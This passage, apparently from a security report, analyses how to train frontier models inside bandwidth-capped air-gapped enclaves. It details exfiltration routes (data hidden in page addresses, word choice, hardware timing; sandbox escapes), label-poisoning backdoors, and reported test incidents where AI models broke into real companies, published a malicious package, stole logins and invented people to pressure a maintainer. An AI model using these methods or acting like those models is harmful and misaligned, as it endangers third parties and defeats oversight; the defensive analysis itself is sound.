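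Many actions don't need to run untested code. A coding agent spends much of its time opening and searching files, and a developer could keep a plain-text copy of the library's source code in the enclave for the model to read with signed tools. Suppose 30 of the 50 actions only read or search, 10 edit a file and 10 run something. Only the edits and the programs to run would have to leave the enclave, which cuts the traffic by 60 per cent. The drawback is that the model would have to use separate tools for reading and running. Agents often combine the two in one command, and this setup would train them not to.

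Together with the compression described earlier, these measures would bring the illustrative run well under the one-year cap. An attacker could still hide data in the remaining commands, so the developer has to check those commands.

The protected model could also send out only a plan for a weaker model to carry out. A 500-token plan for each rollout would cut the traffic by a factor of 20. This is a sensible way to run experiments but a poor way to train a coding agent, because reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that led to a good score, and the weaker model would take most of those actions. The protected model would learn to write plans that suit the weaker model, and it would get a low score when a good plan failed because the weaker model made a mistake.

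### A separate execution zone in the same building

Another option is to build a sandbox zone beside the machines that hold the weights. The effect depends on whether the zone is inside or outside the enclave.

If the zone is outside the enclave but in the same secured area of the building, every command still counts against the cap, but the cables are simpler to protect. A zone a few metres away needs neither the hardened, alarmed conduits that Thiergart and colleagues require for all enclave traffic that leaves the shielded area, even if it is encrypted, nor the two encryption devices from different suppliers that they require on links between facilities.

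If the sandbox zone is inside the capped boundary, with its own wall between it and the weights, the model's commands to the sandboxes no longer count toward the enclave's outbound limit. The developer can then set a generous limit on traffic from the inference servers to the sandboxes and keep the strict one on traffic leaving the enclave. With an inner limit of 44 megabits per second, ten times the average, copying 2 terabytes of weights into the zone would take about four days. An attacker would then need another year to get the copy out through the outer cap.

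Very little data would have to leave such a zone. Scores go straight to the trainer. Researchers need to read some rollouts to see what the agents are doing, but a sample of eight per step, with commands and results, would total only about 2 gigabytes over 1,000 steps.

The drawback is that untested code would run inside the enclave's perimeter, which the draft's rule on approved software is meant to prevent. A program that escaped its sandbox would have only one barrier left between it and the weights, instead of two. The strict cap would still limit bulk theft, but it wouldn't stop sabotage, such as tampering with the training run, or the theft of a small secret like an encryption key.

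Sandboxes in the surrounding network are the better choice for a developer that can get its commands under the cap. The inner zone makes more sense for tasks whose output can't shrink much, such as producing images or large data files. A developer that uses the inner zone should run it on separate physical machines, connected only to the controller and to an inbound supply of sandbox images.

### What has to come in

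Sandboxes without internet access can use only what the developer has already brought in. For coding tasks, that means operating system images, copies of code repositories, the packages the code depends on, and environments bought from vendors.

The volume is large but manageable. If a developer has 50,000 tasks and each needs its own 2-gigabyte image, the images total 100 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could carry in about 22 hours. Images usually share most of their contents, so the real total would be lower.

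Everything, including code and configuration files, has to pass automatic screening in the staging area, and people review some or all of what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues warn that malicious code may include passages written to mislead an AI reviewer, and say that no current method reliably detects material prepared by a sophisticated attacker.

The developer also has to remove everything in a repository that is later than the point where the task begins. A repository normally includes the history of every change, and if the task is based on a real bug, that history may contain the fix. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* lists version history as one of the common places where models find answers they are supposed to work out.

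Environments from vendors are the hardest of these to check because they contain working programs. An environment may include a simulated company's database, several tools and a scoring program. Some environments may also need to connect to a licence server or to another company's model that grades the answers, and those connections would fail inside an air gap. The developer should ask for self-contained images, with the source code for every part, and test them with networking turned off.

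The scoring program needs the closest review because it determines what the model learns. A program that gives high scores to code with a subtle security flaw would train the model to write such code, and this attack would work even if nothing escaped from a sandbox. If a specialist needed two hours to review each environment, reviewing 2,000 would take 4,000 hours, or about a year for two people. A leading developer could afford this, but it would delay each new delivery unless the team were larger.

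Scoring programs also shouldn't run beside the trainer. A developer with thousands of them can't test and sign each one to the standard required for enclave software. The programs also have to read files the model produced, which might be designed to exploit a bug in the program reading them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the company's sandbox requirement to software "that could be compromised while processing model outputs", which includes scoring programs. Each scoring program can run in its own fresh sandbox and send back a single number.

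### The weak point in OpenAI's sandboxes

In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the internet from their isolated sandboxes through a shared package service that had its own internet access. They then broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The technology site The Stack points out that OpenAI had deliberately given the sandboxes access to the service, so their design was not the problem.

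This was an evaluation, not a training run, and OpenAI wasn't using an SL5-style enclave. The lesson still applies, because training runs use the same kind of sandbox, and a sandbox is only as isolated as the services it can reach. A developer who checks only whether the sandbox itself has an internet connection will miss a connection through one of those services.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company now bars high-risk research workloads from "direct or transitive Internet access", where transitive means through another system. These workloads may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and only where the work requires it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads can use the same service to fetch live pages.

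The code that models write must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which have their own operating system and so are harder to escape than ordinary containers. Each sandbox is behind two independent sets of network controls, one for the sandbox itself and one for the whole cluster, so that a mistake in either doesn't open a way out. OpenAI is also preventing workloads from changing their own network boundaries, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

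OpenAI applied these rules gradually, first pausing the affected work, then restoring a more limited way to run code and reviewing the workloads one at a time. By 18 August, it required the strictest controls for cybersecurity work and for its Astra models, but many Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new system. While it was strengthening the sandboxes, OpenAI also announced stronger protection and encryption of the Astra weights.

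OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the rebuilt environments, and published the results in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). Some agents combined several bugs to escape from microVMs, and others passed hidden signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the open-source projects involved, including the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for these signals. It said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about.

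These results count against relying on a virtual machine alone to separate a model's code from anything valuable. They also affect how much hardware a developer needs. Because a sandbox sits idle while the model writes its next command, letting several share a processor saves money, but it also lets them affect one another's timing. A developer who wants fully independent rollouts needs to give each one its own cores, and perhaps keep sandboxes for different tasks on different machines.

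The findings also support running the sandboxes in the surrounding network rather than the inner zone. If capable models can sometimes escape a hardened microVM, the developer should expect occasional escapes and run the sandboxes where an escape would do limited damage.

### A live mirror or a fixed copy

Agents often need software packages, which a developer can supply through a proxied mirror or a fixed copy. With a proxied mirror, the sandbox requests packages from an internal server, which downloads any it doesn't have from the internet and keeps a copy. With a fixed copy, the developer downloads a collection of packages in advance, screens it in the staging area and moves it into the secured network by one-way transfer. An internal server then serves the files, and requests for missing packages fail.

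The mirror is easier to use because it offers nearly every package, including versions released that morning, so staff don't have to predict what the agents will need. But it is connected to the internet and acts on requests that a model wrote. Even if the mirror has no bugs, the model can use it to send short messages outside, because each request for a package the mirror doesn't hold passes on a name that the model chose. The mirror probably does have bugs, since it is a fairly complex program that has to process files from strangers.

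A mirror also brings in new packages before anyone has had time to notice a problem. The malicious versions of LiteLLM that led to the breach at Mercor were available for only about 40 minutes. A mirror could have fetched one, while a fixed copy limited to packages at least two weeks old would have avoided them. Models also sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for someone to download it. With a fixed copy, the invented name produces an error.

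The fixed copy also helps training because every attempt at a task uses exactly the same software. Differences in score therefore come from what the model did, not from updates between attempts. A developer can also rerun an old task months later and compare the results fairly.

Its main disadvantage is that it is incomplete and goes out of date. This matters little for tasks prepared in advance, because the task's builder knows which packages the solution needs and can include them in the image. It matters more for open-ended work in which the agent chooses its own tools. If a fifth of the packages the agent asks for are missing, it may learn to avoid installing anything and write its own inferior versions instead. It would then do the same for customers, who do have internet access.

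Regular updates can reduce this problem. The internal server records each failed request, and once a week a staff member reviews the list and has the useful packages downloaded outside. A list of 1,000 names is about 20 kilobytes, so a person can check all of it before it leaves and remove any name that doesn't match a real package. The new packages arrive through the staging area with the next weekly import.

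Sandboxes working on different tasks all share the internal server, even though it has no internet connection. The developer should make it read-only, so that an agent can't store anything there for another to find, and keep it on its own machine with no route to the rest of the network. A server that only provides files from a fixed list can be a very small program, which makes it much easier to secure than a mirror.

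The SL5 draft's air gap rules out a live package mirror in the secured network. A developer that adopts a capped enclave without the outer air gap could still run one. This would save its staff a weekly update, but it would also keep the kind of service that failed at OpenAI. The risk isn't justified for coding tasks, where the developer knows most of the packages in advance.

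## Web access and outside services during training

A developer can choose most of a coding agent's software packages in advance, but an agent that answers research questions decides which web pages it needs as it works and has to request each one.

### Reading a page sends a message

To open a web page, a computer looks up the site's numerical address in a public directory, then sends the site a request that names the page. A search sends the query to the search engine. The companies that run the directory, the search engine and the site can each record the request they receive, its time and the network it came from. An agent therefore sends data out whenever it reads the web, even if it never posts anything or fills in a form.

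The model writes the queries and often the page addresses, and either can carry a hidden message. An attacker who owns a website can make an agent request nonexistent pages there, with a piece of the weights encoded in each address. The site returns an error, but its log keeps the address. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident gives a hypothetical but "highly representative" example of an address containing an agent's answer to one question and a request for the answer to another.

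Honest queries also reveal information. A search company that received thirty searches about running AI chips at higher temperatures would learn what the developer is interested in, and it would receive a new set of searches for every rollout.

### Six sources of pages and responses

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* reprints the format of Search-R1, an early search agent. The model writes a query between one pair of markers, and the system inserts the results between another pair. The agent receives only text, so a developer can change where the results come from without changing the agent. The table lists the main sources, starting with those that send the least data outside.

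| Source | What leaves the secured network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored crawl with a local search index | Nothing | Outdated pages and missing links |
| Copies of websites | Nothing | Few sites, no real accounts or payments |
| Recorded responses | Nothing | No answer to a new request |
| Imitated services | Nothing | Wrong or inconsistent responses |
| Fetcher limited to approved addresses | Requests to the approved sites | Many useful sites missing |
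| Live access | Every query and page request | Real people and systems within reach |

A crawl is a large collection of web pages that a program has visited and saved. The developer reduces each page to text and builds an index for finding the passages that best match a query. If 200 million pages average 10 kilobytes of text, they take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one server.

The search server runs a fixed program on fixed data and, unlike a code sandbox, never runs anything the model writes. The developer can therefore test it, sign it and put it in the weight enclave. The developer has to run the server on its own machines, because a stored crawl on another company's machines still exposes every query to that company.

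*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that searched ClueWeb22, a stored web crawl, during training and the live web during testing. The agent could send up to three queries at a time and received cleaned passages. It had no separate tool for opening pages.

A search agent can learn most of what it needs from a stored crawl, including how to word a query, when to try another, and when it has enough evidence to stop. But stored pages go out of date, and many of their links lead to pages that weren't saved. If the answer key is newer than the crawl, training penalizes the agent for correctly reporting what it read. Writing the questions from the stored pages avoids this problem.

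Copies of websites let an agent practice clicking, filling in forms and placing orders, as well as reading. For an online shop, the developer installs the shop's software, fills it with invented products and customers, and resets it after each attempt. A scoring program can check the shop's database to see whether the right order exists. Unlike a real shop, the copy has no fraud checks, real payments or other shoppers. Because it runs complicated software on input from the model, it belongs in the surrounding network with the code sandboxes. Clicks and form entries count against the enclave's cap, but they use little of it because they are short.

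With recorded responses, the developer saves real exchanges with a service and replays the saved response when an agent makes the same request. This works for a currency converter, which receives a limited range of requests, but it works badly for search, because agents word their queries differently. Even if 99 per cent of requests match a recording, an agent that makes 130 requests has only a 27 per cent chance that all of them will match. If 95 per cent match, the chance is about one in 800.

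To improve coverage, the developer can give a released model the same tasks outside the secured network, with live web access, and save every page it opens. The protected model then trains on those pages. Gaps remain where the protected model would have opened different pages, perhaps because it had a better approach.

Simulated services produce new responses to new requests. A small program can simulate a calendar or a bank by following written rules and keeping an accurate record of appointments or balances. A language model can simulate a search engine by writing the results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) explains that ZeroSearch did this and gradually made the simulated documents worse so that the agent learned to cope with poor sources.

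A model that imitates web pages and outside services can run in the enclave because it only writes text, but it uses AI chips that could do other work. It may also invent facts. An agent that compares two invented pages practices comparing documents but learns little about which real sources to trust. A model that imitates a shop might also sell an item it said was out of stock three steps earlier.

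A fetcher is a separate server that retrieves pages for the agents. Limiting it to a list of approved addresses, such as an encyclopedia and official statistics, restricts who receives the agents' requests but not what the requests contain. Sites where anyone can post are poor candidates for the list because an agent could leave messages there for others to collect. Even a strict fetcher, like live access, breaks the air gap in the SL5 draft.

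### Training on substitutes

The cleanest comparison of local and live search is in *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that searches with both text and images. The researchers trained two models with identical settings for a single pass through the data, one searching a local copy of Wikipedia and the other using a live Google search service. Across five benchmarks, the model trained on live search was 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average, and the locally trained model kept over 96 per cent of the live-trained model's performance. Local training was also 13 times as fast, taking 457 seconds instead of 6,018.

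Many developers would accept a gap this small for the speed alone. The gap might widen in a longer run, once the agent had learned what it could from Wikipedia.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to imitate an agent's environment. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires agents to collect many separate facts, an agent trained on simulated search had an F1 score of 50.3 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for one trained on a live search engine. F1 combines the share of required facts the agent found with the share of its answers that were right.

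Both agents cut their searches from about 5 per question to about 3.5, but they changed how many pages they opened in opposite directions. The agent trained on simulated search went from opening 2.5 pages per question to opening 4, while the one trained on live search went down to 1.5. The researchers had deliberately left details out of the simulated search results so that the agent had to open the pages, whereas real search results often contained enough to answer the question.

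The agent trained in simulation learned to be thorough, which may explain its higher score. It made about 7.5 requests per question, compared with 5 for the other agent, so it would be slower and send out more data once it had live access. A developer who controls the simulated results can train for either behavior, but has to know which one it wants.

*SearchGym* (2026) also reports good results from a simulated web. Its documents were generated to match a set of verified facts, so every question had an answer that the agent could find. A 7-billion-parameter model trained there beat ASearcher, which was trained on the live web, by an average of 10.6 per cent across nine benchmarks. The margin is relative, so a score of 50 would become about 55. The two agents also differed in training methods and data, so the margin doesn't measure the effect of the simulated web alone.

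The same difficulty affects the main evidence on the other side. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compares agents with about 7 billion parameters and concludes that those trained on static or simulated pages "consistently underperform" those trained on the live web. It puts Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ZeroSearch in the weaker group, and DeepResearcher, ASearcher and WebSailor in the stronger one. But it acknowledges that other choices may have affected the results. WebSailor, for example, was trained on carefully constructed questions, which may have helped it as much as live access did.

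Most of this evidence also comes from small models, and many of the tasks are short. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports that agents using a fixed Wikipedia collection averaged only about two searches per question. A frontier model that spends hours on one question may depend much more on pages that a stored collection lacks.

### What live training adds

The strongest reason to train on the live web is that customers will use the agent there. Real search engines return advertisements, near-duplicates and pages written to rank well. Sites time out, require a login or change their layout. A developer can imitate any of these problems once it knows about them, but live training also exposes the agent to problems the developer didn't anticipate. In the Qwen experiment, the agent picked up the useful habit of skipping unnecessary pages, and it did so only from real results.

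A developer can use both a simulator and the live web. The survey describes WebSailor-V2, which used a simulator for quick experiments and a managed live environment for the final training. This order is efficient, but it is awkward for an enclave because the model goes online when it is most capable and most worth protecting. A safer approach is to train a released model live, see where its behaviour changes, and use the findings to improve the simulator for the protected model.

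Constantin reported in 2026 that OpenAI had cut the live internet from all its frontier model training. The company has apparently decided that it can do without live access, though this doesn't show that its agents are as good as they would have been with it.

### One research question, counted

Suppose an agent has to find out which cooling methods would let a data centre run its chips hotter. It makes 30 searches and reads 100 pages. At 60 bytes per query and 100 bytes per page address, the model writes 1.8 kilobytes of queries and 10 kilobytes of addresses. A live fetcher adds 500 bytes of standard technical information to each of the 130 requests, or 65 kilobytes in total.

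| | Live fetcher | Index in surrounding network | Index in enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the enclave | 12 KB | 12 KB | Nothing |
| Leaves the secured network | 77 KB | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outsiders who see requests | A search company and up to 100 sites | None | None |

The 77-kilobyte figure is for a fetcher that downloads only the text of each page. A full browser also requests images, scripts and advertisements, often from other companies. At 50 extra requests per page, reading 100 pages would add 5,000 requests.

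A single question sends out very little data, but a training run includes millions of them. If all 8,192 rollouts in each step of the illustrative run were this size, and a step still took ten minutes, the queries and addresses leaving the enclave would average 1.3 megabits per second, about two and a half times the one-year cap. With a live fetcher, the run would also send out about 410 searches and 1,370 page requests every second, and many sites would block that much automated traffic.

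An attacker could encode data in the addresses of requested web pages. A 100-character address can carry about 75 bytes, so the 819 million page requests in a 1,000-step run could carry 61 gigabytes. At that rate, sending out 2 terabytes of weights would take 33 runs, or about two if the attacker first compressed them 16-fold.

The developer can remove most of this channel's capacity by having the agent choose pages by number. If each search returns ten results, the agent has 300 to choose from by the end, and identifying one takes just over 8 bits. The 100 choices then take about 100 bytes instead of 10,000. The traffic leaving the enclave falls to 0.2 megabits per second, which is under the cap, and the page requests in a whole run could hide less than a gigabyte. The queries could hide about 11 gigabytes, so they become the main place to hide data.

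The fetcher has to refuse any address it didn't supply, so the agent can no longer guess a likely one. Links within pages also need numbers, and there must be a limit on how many the agent can choose from, because a hostile page with a million links would let each choice carry 20 bits of information. The search company can still see the subject of the research unless the searches go to a local index or an imitated search engine instead.

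### Tests that were online by mistake

In July 2026, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

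In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and took login details and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found simulated instructions for staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public collection of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model then stole and used. In its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

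In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the system was real.

OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because the fictional target had the same name. Meta said that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). It blamed the model's internet access on an error by its testing partner (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026). An Irregular spokesperson called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking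 incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026).

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

### The dispute over realistic tests

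The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a related incident in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also found and used messages and login details that other agents had left on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

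These incidents started an argument about whether such tests should be online. Security companies have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation, but some specialists now think an isolated test can't show what a model would do in a real attack. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Bloomberg that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" (republished in Claims Journal as *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026). Lahav and others suggest controlled access to realistic online environments, which could include the internet.

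They have a point, since a test that underestimates a model could lead a developer to release it with weak safeguards. But some tests that run online don't need to. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so they could download tools, and a stored collection would have met much of that need. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. With tighter controls and live monitoring in place, it could resume most of its tests by October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

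Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. Anthropic also wants models to be told "You should not access the internet" rather than that they have no access, because a false statement about the environment can make real systems look simulated.

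### How far the lesson carries to training

In these unusual evaluations, the developers or testers had turned off some safeguards and told the models to break into something. An agent learning to answer research questions isn't told to do that, so the rate of incidents should be much lower.

However, training involves far more attempts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, the 8.2 million rollouts of the illustrative run would produce about 350 incidents, and even a hundredth of that rate would produce three or four. Training could also reinforce the behaviour if, for example, an agent got a high score by using someone else's login details.

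Agents in OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs gained unintended internet access in May 2026, several weeks before the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that it used the pause to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. In October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

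The incidents also show that a poor substitute can lead an agent to look elsewhere. Opus 4.7 did this after it had difficulty reaching its simulated target, and Anthropic warns that agents often do so when a target is offline or a task is impossible. A stored crawl with missing pages or a broken copy of a shop can create the same situation thousands of times a day. The developer should check that each task can be completed with the material provided, and reward the agent for reporting when it can't finish.

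It also has to make sure that no working connection to the internet exists. Irregular's environments were meant to be offline, but a written policy wasn't enough to keep them offline. Anthropic has since described setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so that a connection stays closed if someone forgets to configure it. The air gap in the SL5 draft goes further, because a wrong setting can't put an agent online when there is no physical connection.

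An agent trained over millions of attempts on imitation shops and banks may come to assume that real ones are imitations too. Mythos 5 made that mistake in a test it had been told was simulated. No published experiment measures whether simulated training makes the mistake more common. Until one does, developers can tell their agents to treat every system as real and score them on whether they do.

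### Tasks with no good substitute

Opening accounts and making payments are hard to imitate well. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, the account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. Services use such obstacles, along with fraud checks, to keep automated users out, and they have little reason to reveal how the checks work. An agent trained on a copied sign-up page would learn to fill in the form but not to recognise when it needs a person's permission or help.

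It is also hard to give the agent realistic practice in dealing with people. A language model can play a customer service clerk, but the agent would learn what persuades that model, which may be more patient and easier to persuade than a real clerk. The developer could use its own staff for some of these conversations, but this would be as slow and expensive as human rating.

Some services, such as share price feeds and hotel booking sites, are useful only because their data keeps changing. A nightly import can keep news and prices less than a day old, and crawls from several dates can teach an agent to notice when a page is out of date. But an agent that books a room on a copy of a booking site never finds out that someone else took it a second earlier. An agent also can't learn from a copy whether an advertisement it wrote sold anything.

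For tasks that depend on live outside services, such as booking hotels, a developer can let a released model work with the real services and bring a record of its attempts into the enclave. Because a different model produced the record, it is not on-policy data and suits supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning. The developer can also leave the skill out, since a model that a company keeps for its own research rarely needs it. Such a model mainly needs papers, documentation and code, which a stored collection supplies well.

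Such a model may eventually need to order physical experiments from an outside laboratory, because no simulator can reliably predict a new result. These experiments take days, so the delay from human review, which is too long for web searches, hardly matters. A staff member can read each order, remove anything the laboratory doesn't need to know, and carry the results back through the staging area.

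## Checking what crosses the boundary in each direction

A staff member can read every laboratory order before it leaves the enclave, because the orders are short and few, but a week's worth of answers for rating is far too long to read. The developer has to decide which checks programs will do, which people will do, and how much remaining risk to accept. It also has to check what comes in, because an attacker can use labels, text and environments to influence what the model learns.

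### What makes a transfer reviewable

Reviewers can check a transfer only if they know what it should contain. A fixed format lets a program reject anything unexpected, and a maximum size limits the damage when the checks miss something. A stated purpose helps reviewers spot content that doesn't belong, such as source code in a batch meant for rating the model's tone. Investigators need a log of transfers to find out later what left the enclave. The reviewer must be able to refuse a transfer without asking the team that is waiting for it.

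Governments already have rules like this for classified systems. Australia's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a trustworthy source (a person or an approved service) to review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a secret system. For manual exports, staff also validate the signature and search the text for keywords, and data that fails a check goes into quarantine. Ideally, the transfer log records who authorised the transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. Someone has to verify the whole log at least monthly.

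Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) against relying on "a single appliance" between two networks to eliminate risk. A developer likewise needs a series of checks, each for a different problem.

### Sending a batch of outputs to raters

Suppose the developer in the illustrative example sends its weekly 100,000 pairs of answers to an outside vendor. A release process based on the Australian rules might look like this:

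1. **Select.** Staff outside the enclave choose the prompts. The model writes two answers to each, and all of them go into the batch. If a program inside could choose which answers to send, an attacker who controlled it could pass on information through the choices.
2. **Strip metadata.** A program copies the item numbers and the text into a new file. This is safer than deleting unwanted fields from the old file, because any field the programmer forgot about stays behind.
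3. **Filter.** Another program rejects answers that are too long or contain invisible characters. It also searches for project names, access keys and personal details.
4. **Sample.** Reviewers read everything the filter flagged and a random sample of the rest. They draw the sample after the batch is final, so nobody can predict which answers they will read.
5. **Sign.** If the reviewers accept the batch, one of them signs it digitally. Any later change to the file makes the signature invalid.
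6. **Send.** A separate gateway checks the signature and the size, records the transfer and releases the file.

The first three steps can run in the weight enclave, because their programs are short and rarely change. The reviewers work in the surrounding secured network, so the batch has already left the enclave and counted against its cap by the time they see it. Their review controls only what goes on to the vendor.

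### How much people can read

The batch contains 200,000 outputs of 1,000 tokens, or about 150 million words. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take 10,000 hours a week, or about 330 full-time readers at 30 hours each. Rating the same answers would take 100 to 390 people, so if the developer could find that many trusted readers, it wouldn't need the vendor. Spending ten seconds on each pair would take only 280 hours, but a reader would see only about 40 of the pair's 1,500 words.

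The developer therefore has to rely on a sample. If a share p of the outputs is bad and reviewers read n of them at random, the chance that they miss every bad one is:

chance of missing them all = (1 − p)^n

For example, if 1 per cent of outputs are bad, each output a reviewer reads has a 99 per cent chance of being fine. The chance that 300 in a row are fine is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The table applies this calculation to the weekly batch. The last two rows also account for reviewers never reading the same output twice, which matters when the sample is a large part of the batch.

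| Bad outputs in the batch | Chance that a sample of 2,400 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Almost zero | 300 | 15 hours |
| 250 | 5% | 2,400 | 120 hours |
| 10 | 89% | 52,000 | 2,600 hours |
| 1 | 99% | 190,000 | 9,500 hours |

Sampling works well for common faults, such as a broken filter that lets project names through in one answer in a hundred. Four people could read 2,400 outputs a week. If they found nothing wrong, the developer could be fairly confident that fewer than one output in 800 was bad, but it couldn't conclude that none were.

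Repeated sampling also helps against a slow leak. An attacker who put ten bad outputs in every weekly batch would have only about a 4 per cent chance of escaping notice for six months. Sampling would probably miss an attacker who needs to send just one message.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad output they read. If they recognise only a share d of the bad outputs they read, the formula becomes (1 − p × d)^n. When d is a half, they have to read about twice as many outputs for the same chance of finding a bad one. When d is zero, they miss every bad output, however many they read.

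### Hidden data that reads normally

Hiding data in ordinary wording brings d close to zero. An attacker who controls the model's choice of words could use "big" to mean 0 and "large" to mean 1. The answer would still be correct and well written, so a reader would have no reason to object.

After checks on the model's outputs, an attacker could still hide roughly 0.1 bit per token, or 100 bits per answer and about 2.5 megabytes per weekly batch. Sending out 2 terabytes of weights at that rate would take about 15,000 years, or nearly 1,000 if the attacker first compressed them 16-fold. But one weekly batch could hold thousands of encryption keys or about twenty 40-page rating manuals.

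A size cap and human review therefore protect against different things:

| What leaves | Does a size cap stop it? | Does human review stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden in ordinary text | Yes, by making the theft too slow | No |
| A plain description of a training method | No | Yes, if someone reads that output |
| A customer's personal details | No | Yes, if someone reads that output |
| An encryption key hidden in ordinary text | No | No |

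Neither measure protects a small secret, so the developer has to keep such secrets away from anything that can write to the outgoing text. Thiergart and colleagues require each AI chip in the enclave to hold encryption keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer can't read. A research idea is harder to isolate, because a model that helps with the research needs access to it.

### Labels coming back

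Labels are the easiest data to check because each row needs only an item number and one of a few values, such as "A", "B", "tie" or "skip". A program can confirm that every number belongs to the batch and appears once, and that every value is on the list. In this format, 100,000 labels take up about 240 kilobytes, and a row has no room for malicious code or a message aimed at an AI system. The order of the rows could still carry a signal to malicious software already inside, so the program should sort them by item number. Raters' written comments can stay in the surrounding network for staff to read.

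A label in the correct format may still be deliberately false. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker reverses some of the labels to create a backdoor. A model with this backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then complies with harmful requests.

The result depended heavily on the training method. With direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the labels, reversing 1.5 per cent of them made the attack work 93 per cent of the time on a small model, and reversing 2 per cent made it work every time. When the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, reversing 5 per cent did almost nothing. But reversing 5 per cent worked on larger models if the attacker had also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning data. A developer that tests each stage separately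 could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

In the illustrative example, 2 per cent of the labels is 2,000 a week, the full output of two to eight raters. The strict format makes an attack harder, though, because the attacker in the experiment also added the phrase to the prompts, which a rater who returns only numbers and values can't do. Raters in live sessions could, because they write their own prompts.

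A dishonest rater in the batch process could still choose which labels to reverse. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can change only the labels in a dataset, and notes that related work has mostly studied random errors. Chosen errors can do more harm than random ones. *SAFER* (2025) cites research in which reversing 0.3 per cent of labels was enough to manipulate a model. In the example, that would be 300 labels a week.

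Other results are less alarming. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10 per cent of the preference pairs made a backdoor more effective only to a limited extent. The experiments used different models, data and attacks, so they don't establish a percentage of bad labels that a developer can safely ignore.

The developer can make targeted lying harder by assigning pairs to raters at random and having three people label each pair. If 2 per cent of raters are dishonest, only about 0.12 per cent of pairs will have two or more dishonest raters. However, honest raters often disagree, and one dishonest rater can then cast the deciding vote. Test items with known answers catch careless raters but may miss someone who lies only about one rare subject. The developer should also compare raters' labels with an AI judge's and look for disagreements that cluster around one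 rater or one subject.

An attacker can still poison the training data when there are no human raters. Sanderson and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with rule-based scoring takes in no outside labels, so an attacker has none to falsify. But it still needs tasks, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that an attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning less than 2 per cent of the training set, without changing the scoring program.

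### Text in the staging area

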